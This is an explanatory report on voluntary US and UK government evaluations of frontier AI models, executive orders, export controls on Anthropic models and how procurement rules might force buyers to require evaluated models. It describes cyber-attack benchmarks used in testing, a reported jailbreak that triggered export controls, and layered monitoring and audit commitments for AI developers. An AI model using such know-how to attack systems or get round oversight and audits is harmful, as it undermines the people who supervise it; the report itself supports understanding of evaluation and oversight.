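# Whether voluntary government evaluations of AI models become requirements for buyers

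## What a government evaluation of an AI model is and what it tells a buyer

Since 2024 the United States government has tested advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and Britain runs a similar programme. A model is the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, and the most capable current models are called frontier models. Evaluators look mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, especially skill at breaking into computer networks. No federal statute requires developers in general to submit their models for testing, or buyers in general to choose a tested model. It is unclear how long buyers will keep that freedom, because purchasing rules, contract terms, statutes, supervisors or courts could each make an evaluation mandatory for them.

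The developer trains and releases the model, and the evaluating body tests it. In the United States the evaluating body is mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the federal standards agency NIST. In Britain it is the AI Security Institute. The buyer is any organisation that acquires a model, or a product containing one, to use, such as a ministry, a defence contractor or a hospital that wants its patient records summarised. The developer and the evaluating body agree on the test. The buyer is not part of that agreement, and often deals only with a software company that rents the model from the developer.

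### Evaluation, certification, authorisation and designation

Official statements about a product come in several kinds, and a purchasing officer who confuses them can easily write a condition that achieves nothing. An evaluation is a test that yields findings. For example, a public laboratory reports the amount of lead in a household's tap water, and the household decides whether to drink it. A certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets a published standard, like the safety mark on an electric kettle. An authorisation is a government decision that someone may use a thing in a given setting, such as a fire officer's permission for a hall to hold two hundred people. A risk designation puts a thing in a class of hazards, as when a regulator classes a solvent as flammable. The designation doesn't measure how well the solvent works, but it does require the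 shopkeeper to store it away from heat.

CAISI evaluates AI models but does not set a pass mark. If a tender required every bidder to offer "a model evaluated by CAISI", a model with very poor results would qualify, because the condition requires only that a test took place. For the condition to exclude poor models, the buyer would have to see the findings and name an acceptable score, and at present buyers can seldom see the findings.

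### CAISI's agreements with developers

The American programme began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI entered research and testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. The agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

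In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (5 May 2026), NIST announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said that the earlier partnerships had new terms to match the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement does not list the models, so a buyer cannot use it to check whether a particular model was evaluated.

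Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards, the training and filtering that make it refuse harmful requests, reduced or removed. Evaluators need this version to measure the most the model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

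CAISI does not need a developer's agreement to test a model if the developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters, because anyone can then download and run it. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, described a notice in which NIST sought companies that could host these open-weight models for CAISI soon after their release, preferably without keeping any data from the tests.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the office concentrates on, along with hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. (CAISSI is the new name for CAISI. NIST has been adopting the term "super intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026.) The list does not cover whether a model summarises a medical record correctly or treats job applicants fairly.

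NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a Chinese model by CAISI and the British institute in July 2026, which gives a fair idea of what the cyber work involves. The evaluators used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They give the model a known flaw and record how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choosing. They also used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines on which the model must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A complete solution is therefore evidence that the model can attack small and weakly defended systems once somebody has given it a way in,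 but weaker evidence that it can attack a well-guarded company.

CAISI also combines results from many tasks into a single capability score. Its method is adapted from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a candidate's ability from questions of differing difficulty. On this scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91 per cent of the time. The score is useful for ranking models, but it has no threshold for what is acceptable.

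### Who receives the findings

NIST presents the agreements as a way to share information, prompt voluntary improvements by developers and keep the government informed. The developer and the agencies are therefore the natural recipients of this information. The public gets what CAISI publishes, which became disputed in June 2026.

About a week after the president signed a new executive order on AI security, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the account and adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing internally and working with other agencies. At the end of the month, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI resume publishing. His office summarises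 the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Publication resumed for Chinese models. On 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on an open-weight model. It covers general capability, cyber capability, safeguard strength and resistance to hijacking, and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for comparison. The Kimi K3 assessment followed within a week, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 came later. NIST's list of CAISI's publications up to December 2026 has no assessment since June focused on an American developer's model. The Kimi K3 assessment gives results for the leading American models only as a group average.

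The halt has therefore ended for one class of models and, as far as the published record shows, continues for the other. It may have deprived buyers of less information than the headlines implied. Even before June, the office's list included little on individual American models beyond a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute, done before either body dropped "safety" from its name. The public record is thin compared with the more than 40 evaluations completed.

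The published reports have also become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also cited reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements, and wrote that one head of the office lost the post after four days in April and the next resigned in July. In November, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this had raised concerns about independence. All of this matters to a buyer who wants to rely on a steady supply of reports chosen for publication on technical grounds, though it has no bearing on whether any particular measurement is correct.

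### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order behind the June pause is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its third section creates a separate testing route in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence agency, has the central role and NIST has only a consulting one. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, required the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to set up the route within 60 days.

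The evaluation starts with a classified benchmark, which the agencies use to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the sentence allowing this doesn't mention buyers.

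The remaining steps form a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. This period comes before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public release. Press accounts often leave this order unclear. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. These partners are the only buyers with a formal role in the procedure.

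Section 3 of the order gives the government no power to refuse a release after the 30 days, and no official issues a pass. Under section 3(c), nobody may read the section as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, though developers may still feel practical pressure to take part. That list does not include purchase or use, so the disclaimer does not in itself prevent an agency from preferring or requiring evaluated models when it spends its own budget. Section 5 rules out any right that a private party could enforce against the government, so a private buyer cannot use the order to make the government share results.

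The framework is secret. The White House declared it final on 3 August 2026 without disclosing the document, the metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Buyers also cannot rely on the NSA to tell them which suppliers take part. Its deputy director spoke publicly about the programme in August but did not name the participating companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

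Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors between the developer and the deciding agencies, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The government would still make the final decisions, as it does in FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take more time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The proposal would make the designation more credible but would not by itself make the results public, because the benchmark would remain classified.

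### Why "covered" marks a hazard

A model is designated a "covered frontier model" because it is good at cyber operations, an ability that serves both attackers and defenders. The designation is therefore a hazard warning, like the flammable label on the solvent described earlier, though a sales team could easily be tempted to present it as a distinction because it sounds official. The benchmark in section 3 measures capability, and the section has no separate test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, keeps a customer's data private or gives correct answers.

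The label is not a ban either. In section 2 of the same order, the president told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A tender that excluded every covered model would therefore deny a security team some of the strongest tools available. Requiring a covered model would select for the ability to attack networks, which a payroll assistant doesn't need. The absence of a designation is hardly more informative. The model may be weak at hacking, its developer may never have asked, or the NSA may have designated it without telling the public, since the order does not require anyone to publish designations.

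### The British institute and NIST's second programme

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures many of the same dangers as CAISI but has been more willing to publish results for a named American model whose weights are not public. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first offered only to a limited group of organisations. The model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In July 2026 AISI published results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek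 V4-Pro, which it tested on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on longer attacks on simulated networks. Such figures go out of date quickly; by the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which a different division of the agency announced in July 2026, measures how well models perform useful tasks and has little to do with danger. Models cannot have seen the test data in training, because NIST keeps it private. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). Anyone who accepts the rules can submit a model, and NIST plans a public leaderboard showing each eligible model's name, scores and their uncertainty. The programme is still very small. It launched with three tests and results from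 a single model, and its road map sets out four phases of growth towards hundreds of tasks, without dates (NIST, 2026). NIST warns in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and says that it does not approve or endorse the products it tests.

### What a buyer can and cannot learn

Suppose a regional hospital wants a model to summarise patient records, and a supplier's brochure describes its model as government-tested. The hospital first needs to know which version the government tested. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators switched off system-level safeguards that are on in the publicly available versions of the closed American models. The British institute tested the preview of Claude Mythos, and the version Anthropic released to the public in June had additional guardrails. A result from a stripped-down or earlier version indicates roughly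 how much harm the underlying model could do if misused, but it is a poor guide to how the purchased product will behave on a ward.

The programmes differ in what else they offer such a buyer.

| Programme | What a buyer can learn | What a buyer cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing | Which developers have announced agreements; detailed findings on some Chinese open-weight models | The findings on most American models, or whether CAISI tested the version on sale |
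| Executive Order 14409 | The procedure, and the kind of hazard that a designation marks | The threshold, the participating developers and the results |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber results for some named models, including a closed American one | How a later or more heavily guarded version would score; how well the model does ordinary work |
| NIST's AITE | How named models score on a few image tasks, once NIST has tested them | Whether a model is dangerous; how it would do on the buyer's own task |

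The hospital's question, whether the summaries are right, falls in the right-hand column throughout. AITE offers a partial remedy. An organisation can join as a data provider and submit a dataset and a task, and NIST will measure leading models on them. But NIST will take very few submissions in the early phases, and will choose them by how easy they are to add and how much they would contribute. Most buyers will have to run their own tests or pay someone to do so. NIST seems to expect this, because when NIST (2026) released draft guidance on AI evaluations for comment in August 2026, it named procurement specialists among the people it hoped to hear from. CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluation during federal procurement.

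## How far participation is voluntary for developers

American officials call the testing of frontier models voluntary, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that developers have no legal duty to take part, that officials won't punish those who refuse, or that refusing does a developer no serious harm, so it can still launch on time, keep its customers and stay on workable terms with the government. Participation can be voluntary in one sense but not another, as with an invitation to a weekend event at work. The contract doesn't require anyone to go, and the manager won't dock the pay of those who stay at home, but if only the people who attend get promoted, few ambitious employees will feel free to refuse.

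The American programme does not legally require developers to take part. CAISI's agreements bind only the developers that sign them, and under Executive Order 14409 a developer chooses whether to bring a model to the government. Whether a developer that refuses is penalised or seriously disadvantaged depends on how the government treats developers in practice, and most of the evidence on that comes from the summer of 2026.

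### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which the department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence for a product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. The law firm called the step unprecedented.

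Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public only days before, while keeping the related Mythos 5 under tighter control. The letter barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. It took effect at once but did not forbid Americans to use the models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that same day because it had no reliable way to check who its users were.

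The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relied on Anthropic's description, which said the letter cited "national security authorities" as its basis. The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, Anthropic replied that the issue was relatively simple and that the same thing was already publicly available elsewhere. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) described a wider worry in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

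The department lifted the controls in two stages. In late June it dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the letter granting this, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including actively looking for security problems and dealing with them.

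This episode is evidence of how quickly a developer can lose a product once officials are unhappy with it, but it was probably not a penalty for refusing a test. Anthropic had had a testing agreement with the government since 2024, and the reported complaint was about a flaw in its safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore act without the consultations that the June order prescribes for designating a covered model. Anthropic also made its commitment on future releases while the controls were still in force, when refusing could have been very expensive.

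### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners", and it had told the government who they were. In a post that began "Bad news", chief executive Sam Altman said the company had been planning an open-access launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

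OpenAI would have broken no known rule by refusing. Executive Order 14409 provides for trusted partners, but the agencies had until August to set up the procedure, so OpenAI postponed its launch for a stage that did not yet formally exist, though by only twelve days. It is harder to say what consequences OpenAI expected from a refusal, but it had just watched a competitor lose its newest models overnight, and any sensible company would have taken this into account.

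### The unpublished August framework

The White House declared the order's testing framework final on 3 August but did not publish it. The next day it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models, and reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. Their unhappiness is understandable, because companies that were not at the meeting had to guess what officials wanted instead of asking them.

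Members of Congress complained in the same week of an "ad-hoc" strategy. Meanwhile, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the large companies were suggesting ways to keep receiving federal contracts. As a customer, the government can also put pressure on developers.

The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how voluntary the framework is, because they cannot see whether it sets any consequences for developers that decline or what it offers those that accept.

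### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The sixth was Elon Musk, whose company appears as xAI in some accounts and as SpaceX in others. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes or paraphrases most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

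- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls from outside;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

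The Accord seems to have come from a developer. Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the executives agreed to it, according to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. The Accord has no penalties, and at first it had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. On the evidence so far, a company faces much milder consequences for staying out of the Accord than for refusing a request to delay a launch.

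The text that ANI reproduces contains nothing about government purchasing and places no duty on anyone who buys a model. It mentions customers only as people to reassure. The companies are to develop their technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and the four layers are meant to give both groups confidence that the technology is working as intended. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026), written for federal contractors, who would care about a purchasing condition, lists the same four layers but no such condition. The executive order on terminology that Trump signed that day mentions contracts only to spare agencies from revising existing ones. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law, but even then the steps as written would apply to developers.

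On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, in the White House's wording as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The order of the deadlines is slightly odd, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against.

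These audits differ from government evaluations because the company hires the auditor, who examines whether the company's controls work as intended and reports to its board. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If so, a developer with undemanding controls could easily pass its audit, and the hospital considering its product would learn little from the result.

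### The argument that this is licensing in practice

Conner argues that the events of the summer add up to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reached much the same view in June. Their case can be set out as follows:

This section assumes that a government is in substance running a licensing system, whatever it calls the arrangement, if it decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it.

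In June the government showed that it was willing to take a released model away from the public and could do so without a new statute.

Premise 3: Other developers drew the lesson, and OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 until the government cleared it.

Premise 4: Developers cannot look up the standards, so they can only find out whether a model is acceptable by asking.

Conclusion: The developers of the most capable models need the government's permission to release them, although no law requires it.

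The premise that the standards are hidden comes mainly from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026). When Trump signed the order, its author predicted that it would produce an involuntary system of prior approval. By late June, the author thought nobody knew the requirements, not even the administration. The requirements may since have become clear to the companies that have seen the August framework, but everyone else still doesn't know them.

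The evidence that the government can remove a model is very strong, because it has done so. The evidence about OpenAI's motives is weaker. Conner is certain that the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic, and the dates make this plausible, but OpenAI's statement describes a request within an "ongoing engagement" and does not mention a threat. The argument also rests on only two companies over four weeks, before the agencies had finished their procedure. Later releases would show whether the government now expects to approve every leading model or was improvising in an unusual month, but secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check.

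Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He objects to the president exercising this power without published rules, court review or the consent of Congress, and he wants a statute that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily under those safeguards. Such a law would end the secrecy, but it would also give the government an explicit power over releases that the present framework lacks.

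Those who regard participation as voluntary can point first to the order's disclaimer, which bars anyone from reading its section on testing as authorising a mandatory licence. The Commerce Department's June action relied on export controls, which do not depend on the order, so it doesn't show that anyone broke the disclaimer, and Conner overstates the conflict in calling it a stark contradiction. Still, the disclaimer gives developers little protection, because it limits only what officials can do with that section.

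A better objection is that no federal statute requires approval for a release or gives the government power to refuse one. Export controls are a partial substitute for that power because they cover transfers to foreign persons, but in principle a developer could still serve Americans whose citizenship it had verified. Anthropic found that this option is of little use for a mass-market product with users and staff from many countries.

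Developers have also supported oversight in public. Zuckerberg drafted the Accord, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would make outside testing of frontier models compulsory. Companies that ask for binding rules are hard to describe simply as victims of coercion. Still, a company that fears the government has an obvious reason to praise its programmes, and Altman's "Bad news" shows more directly how a developer feels about a delayed launch than any signature on the Accord does.

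Testing is voluntary in law, and none of these episodes clearly shows a developer being penalised for refusing it. But for the few companies whose models approach or exceed Mythos in capability, cooperating before release looks close to mandatory in practice. A developer of a modest document-sorting model can probably ignore the programme without consequence.

### Pressure on developers and duties on buyers

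Even if Conner's conclusion is correct, it does not mean that buyers must choose an evaluated model. Lutnick's letter went to Anthropic, and the request about GPT-5.6 went to OpenAI. Neither required a hospital to ask for evidence of an evaluation or prevented it from buying a model that no official had examined. A buyer has such a duty only if somebody with authority over the buyer creates it, for example by writing it into a contract or a statute.

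Pressure on developers to participate could make it easier for purchasing offices to require evaluated models. If the government evaluates every leading American model before release, an office can set this requirement without losing many of the best-known suppliers. The requirement would then mainly exclude smaller developers, whose models the government had no reason to test.

The more immediate risk for buyers is losing access to a model. Devtake reported that Vercel, which gives software developers access to models through its AI Gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all users of the gateway and said it did not know if or when access would return. If the hospital's record-summarising tool had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on a Friday evening and stayed down for nearly three weeks, unless the supplier had a second model ready. An evaluation would not have helped, because Anthropic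 was already in the testing programme. If anything, insisting on an evaluated model may increase this risk, because the models that interest government evaluators most are also the ones the government is most likely to restrict.

For a few days in June, access also depended on who the buyer was. The entities on the Commerce Department's list could use Mythos 5 again, while the controls remained in place for every organisation the administration had not approved. Customers outside the small preview group for GPT-5.6 also had to wait. In neither case could a buyer gain access by asking for a better-evaluated product.

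Export controls can create one legal duty for buyers, unrelated to evaluation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned companies that they may have to control access wherever they have built a restricted model into internal tools or autonomous agents. American law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. If a foreign radiologist at the hospital used a tool that passed her requests to a restricted model, the hospital could need a licence, even if the government had tested the model thoroughly. That risk ended for Mythos and Fable when Lutnick withdrew the controls, but it would return if the department restricted a future model in the same way.

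## How a purchase can demand an evaluation

A federal agency can ask for an evaluated model without a new law, because it already decides what to buy and how to choose between sellers. It makes these decisions in stages, and it could ask for an evaluation at nearly all of them.

### The stages of a federal purchase

Suppose a federal agency that runs clinics wants a tool like the hospital's to summarise patient records. Its contracting officer, the official who can sign contracts for the government, studies the market and publishes a solicitation, which describes what the agency needs and invites bids. The officer could include an evaluation among those needs, for example by asking for a tool built on a model that CAISI has tested.

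The solicitation also tells bidders how the agency will compare their bids. Procurement lawyers call the criteria "evaluation factors", but the evaluation they refer to is of bids, not models. The U.S. Code's *Planning and Solicitation* (2023) generally requires the agency to disclose every significant factor and its relative importance. Numerical weights are optional. The agency could make an evaluated model a minimum condition and reject any bid without one. It could instead give an evaluation advantage to bids with an evaluated model, so that they score higher but other bids can still win.

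Before awarding the contract, the officer must find that the likely winner is "responsible", meaning able and fit to do the work. The government's main purchasing rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, requires a company to show it has enough money, a satisfactory record and suitable operational controls, which can include quality assurance and safety programmes. An officer could treat participation in government testing as evidence of such controls.

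This is a rather weak way to demand an evaluation. The finding is about the company, which may be a software firm that only rents the model. The Small Business Administration can also overrule an officer who rejects a small business. The rewrite also removes a useful provision. *Part 9* (2026), the official edition that took effect in March, still lists "special standards", which an officer can set for a particular purchase, but that heading is empty in the rewritten text.

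The contract can also require the supplier to use only evaluated models until the contract ends, and to pass that duty on to the developer through a flow-down term. This is the only kind of condition that still binds the supplier if the developer replaces the model six months later.

### Tillipman's three routes

Jessica Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that purchasing could make the June order's voluntary framework compulsory for companies that want federal business. The government is in an unusual position, she notes, because it is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and controls access to federal contracts. On this view, the order's disclaimer about licensing can be sincere, because the compulsion comes from the government's spending. She says the requirement could take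 the form of a statute, formal executive action or informal terms in individual contracts.

The most visible way to make a purchase depend on an evaluation is a statute. Tillipman's model is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use and also changed what private customers could buy. She accepts that Congress may never pass an equivalent for frontier models. If Congress did pass one, it could require a test that nobody had finished designing. A blueprint hosted by OpenAI for federal legislation includes a "procurement gate", but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

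Formal executive action starts with a presidential order, which the White House budget office turns into guidance. Agencies then turn the guidance into contract terms, either by amending their regulations or by issuing class deviations, which can take effect before formal rulemaking. The Department of Energy has already put another of the president's AI orders into a contract clause.

The FAR rewrite shows that agencies can adopt new purchasing rules well before the rules are formally proposed. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the council began posting model deviations from the FAR in 2025 and that virtually all agencies adopted them. The council did not formally propose the new rules on contractor qualifications until September 2026. An agency could likewise apply a condition about evaluated AI models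 for a year or more before the public had a formal chance to comment on it.

The informal route requires only one agency and one contract. A contracting officer can score bidders on whether they participate in the government's framework, or consider participation in the responsibility finding, which determines whether a bidder is qualified to receive the contract. A prime contractor, the company that contracts directly with the agency, can require its suppliers to participate too. A developer that has never signed a federal contract may then face the government's terms because it sells to a federal contractor.

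Some AI purchases involve no scored competition. In an earlier article, *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic an "other transaction" agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that much of the reporting suggested the Pentagon's other frontier-model deals took the same form. These agreements fall outside the FAR, so the terms are whatever the two sides negotiate. An official could ask for an evaluation during the negotiations, and rival developers might never learn of it.

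Tillipman expects developers to go along because the major ones already sell to the government and want to sell more. They had also recently seen what happened to Anthropic. In February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use, and the president told every agency to stop using its technology. A court had temporarily blocked both measures by June. Tillipman writes that contractors lobby and sue over terms they dislike but rarely stop selling to the government. The order sets no penalty for staying out, but lawyers at the firm Skadden made a milder prediction in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), warning that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in securing government contracts.

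### A scored competition with invented numbers

In an invented example, three companies bid for the clinics' contract. The agency scores them out of 100, with up to 45 points for the quality of the summaries, 20 for past work, 30 for price and 5 for using a model the government has evaluated. The lowest bid gets all 30 price points, and higher bids get proportionally fewer. Alder bids $3.00 million, Birch $2.88 million and Cedar $2.40 million.

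| Bidder | Quality | Past work | Price | Evaluated model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 38 | 16 | 24 | 5 | 83 |
| Birch | 40 | 16 | 25 | 0 | 81 |
| Cedar | 33 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 78 |

Alder wins by two points. Without the evaluation column, Birch would have won 81 to 78. The agency therefore pays $120,000 more for a tool it judged slightly worse at summarising records, in exchange for any benefit the evaluation provides.

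Birch can use the scoring weights to calculate what the five points cost it. To beat Alder on price alone, it would have had to bid less than about $2.67 million, which is more than $213,000 below its actual bid. Switching to an evaluated model makes financial sense for Birch if it costs less than that price cut.

In the next round Birch switches and raises its price to $3.00 million to cover the work. It scores 40, 16, 24 and 5, a total of 85. Cedar also switches but absorbs the cost, which brings its total to 83, level with Alder. Every bidder now has the five points, so the points no longer affect who wins. The officer could reasonably drop the criterion, but could also make it a minimum condition. That would exclude none of the usual bidders, so it would appear to have no drawback.

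A minimum condition can exclude the bid that would have scored highest. A fourth company, Dogwood, offers an excellent tool built on an unevaluated model and would score 44, 18, 25 and 0, for a total of 87. Dogwood wins if evaluation is only an advantage, but if evaluation is a minimum condition, the agency rejects the bid without scoring it.

### Whether the advantage becomes a minimum

Tillipman thinks an advantage is often more powerful than a minimum condition at first, because it changes what bidders do before anyone announces a mandate. The invented competition supports this, since Birch and Cedar both changed models without being ordered to. It is less clear that the advantage will later become a minimum condition. Her evidence is that federal assurance frameworks often become requirements, and her two examples are FedRAMP and CMMC, a cybersecurity scheme for defence contractors.

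By her own account, however, FedRAMP began as guidance to agencies on authorising cloud services, and CMMC grew out of rules for handling sensitive information. Neither began as a scoring criterion that earned bidders a few extra points, so although they are good evidence that an advisory framework can become a requirement, they offer little evidence about whether a scoring criterion will. Because both did become requirements, they also can't show how often this happens. Both schemes eventually gave suppliers a definite status that buyers could check, which a CAISI evaluation does not.

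Her other main premise is that agencies will rely on a central assessment because they typically lack the specialists, test environments and access to classified threat information needed to judge a model's cyber capabilities themselves. Agencies also want to avoid blame for choosing a model that later causes a major incident. CAISI's memorandum with the General Services Administration, signed in March, already supports testing on USAi, the platform where agencies try out AI models.

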